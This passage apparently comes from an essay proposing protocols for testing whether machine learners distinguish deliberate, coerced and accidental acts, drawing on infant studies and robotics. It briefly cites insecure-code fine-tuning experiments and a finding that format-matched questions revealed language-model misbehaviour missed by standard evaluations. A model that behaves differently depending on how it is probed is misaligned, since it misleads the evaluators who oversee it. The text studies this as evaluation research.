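Even a perfect score on such questions wouldn't show that a model learns from accidents differently than from deliberate acts. A language model might correctly describe a recording of someone handing over coins as a robbery. If a developer then fine-tunes it on a thousand such recordings by ordinary behaviour cloning, each recording still makes the model more likely to hand over coins. The procedure doesn't use the model's description, although what the model already associates with robbery may affect how far the behaviour spreads.

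Bobu and colleagues' robot can discount an inefficient push without classifying it as an accident. An earlier robot, in Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues' *Learning from Physical Human Corrections, One Feature at a Time* (2018), assumes that each push is meant to change one feature and ignores any change to the others. If someone lowers the robot's arm and accidentally tilts the cup it is holding, the robot can learn about height without learning that the person wants the cup tilted. But if the person meant to change both, the robot would still learn about only one.

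The insecure-code experiments come closest to a matched-pair test of learning in language models, because the harmful and teaching datasets differed only in the stated reason for the code's flaws. But the results depended partly on wording.

A designer could have a model label each recorded transfer as a gift or a robbery, and have the learner ignore those labelled as robberies. Suppose 20 of 100 transfers are robberies, and the model recognises 90% of them but also mistakes 5% of the gifts for robberies. The learner then uses 76 gifts and two robberies, so robberies fall from 20% of its evidence to under 3%. But if both remaining robberies involve threats without a visible weapon, the learner will still draw the wrong conclusion about that kind of threat, so the test has to include several kinds.

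### A protocol for testing machines

To make the pairs, the designer has to know whether each act was meant, which is difficult with recordings from the internet. The coin game with fines suggested earlier would provide forced transfers, and a box that sometimes releases the coins whatever the player does would provide accidental ones. The recordings in each pair should match in the amount transferred, the player's movement and the outcome.

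People should then check that the recordings convey what the designer intended. Lee and colleagues asked ten adults to describe the cartoon of the failed helper, and all ten recognised that the character was trying to help. If adults can't identify a threat from the recording, the designer should supply more context before attributing a mistake to the learner.

A learner may respond to a cue that usually accompanies threats or accidents, as infants may have responded to the blanket. The designer can detect this by varying the cue independently of the threat or accident.

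| Scene | Correct belief in "caring" | Learner that ignores the situation | Learner that reacts to knives |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stranger makes no threat | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| The stranger threatens the person with a knife | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| The stranger is peeling an apple with a knife | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| The stranger threatens to set a dog on the person | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The learner that reacts to knives would get a perfect score on the first two scenes alone, but on all four it does no better than the learner that ignores the situation. Tests of accidents likewise need some people who say "whoops" after a deliberate act and others who say nothing after a real slip.

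*What Does It Take for an Infant to Learn* (Fagard, Rat-Fischer et al., 2016) describes a good model for such controls. Sixteen-month-olds watched an adult use a rake to fetch a toy car, and they learned more if she first reached for the car and said that she couldn't get it. In one control group, a hidden magnet moved the car to attract attention. In another, the adult made the same reaching movement towards an empty spot. Neither helped, so the benefit probably came from showing the infants what she wanted.

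The learner shouldn't see the test situations during training. If it trains on cases involving coins, knives and streets, the designer can test it on cases involving onions in a kitchen, or a manager who threatens to dismiss someone. For language models, the test should also include ordinary questions in the format of the training data, because Dubiński and colleagues found that such questions revealed misbehaviour the standard questions had missed.

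The designer should ask the learner what happened in each scene, if it can answer, and separately measure what it learns. For inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the designer can compare the w inferred after each half of a pair. An imitation learner has no w, so the designer can train one copy on the free gifts and another on the forced transfers, then compare how often each gives coins to a stranger who makes no threat. The copies should start from the same program and train on the same number of examples.

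The pass criterion should be set in advance. Király and colleagues' admission about their first explanation shows what can happen when it isn't. The choice of measure can also change the result. In the part of Heimann and colleagues' study that took place at home or in day care, six of the 33 children copied the head touch within 20 seconds, which wasn't significantly more than before the demonstration. Over the whole response period, 14 did, which was significantly more.

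For the four scenes in the table, a designer might require a belief of at least 0.75 after each free gift and between 0.40 and 0.60 after each threat. The learner would pass if it got all four scenes right in at least 90 of 100 unseen sets. A learner that always answered 0.86 would get no set entirely right, and one that chose at random between 0.86 and 0.50 for each scene would get about six sets entirely right.

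Mild threats need a separate criterion because the correct belief lies between the one for a free choice and the one for a severe threat. If refusing costs the person 10 coins, the belief should be close to 0.66, and a learner that jumps to 0.50 whenever it detects pressure discards evidence.

The designer can then use the two measurements to find the cause of a failure. If the learner can't identify the threat when asked, it may need better recordings or more information about the situation. If it identifies the threat but still infers that the victim is generous, the designer should change the training method or the model of how people choose.
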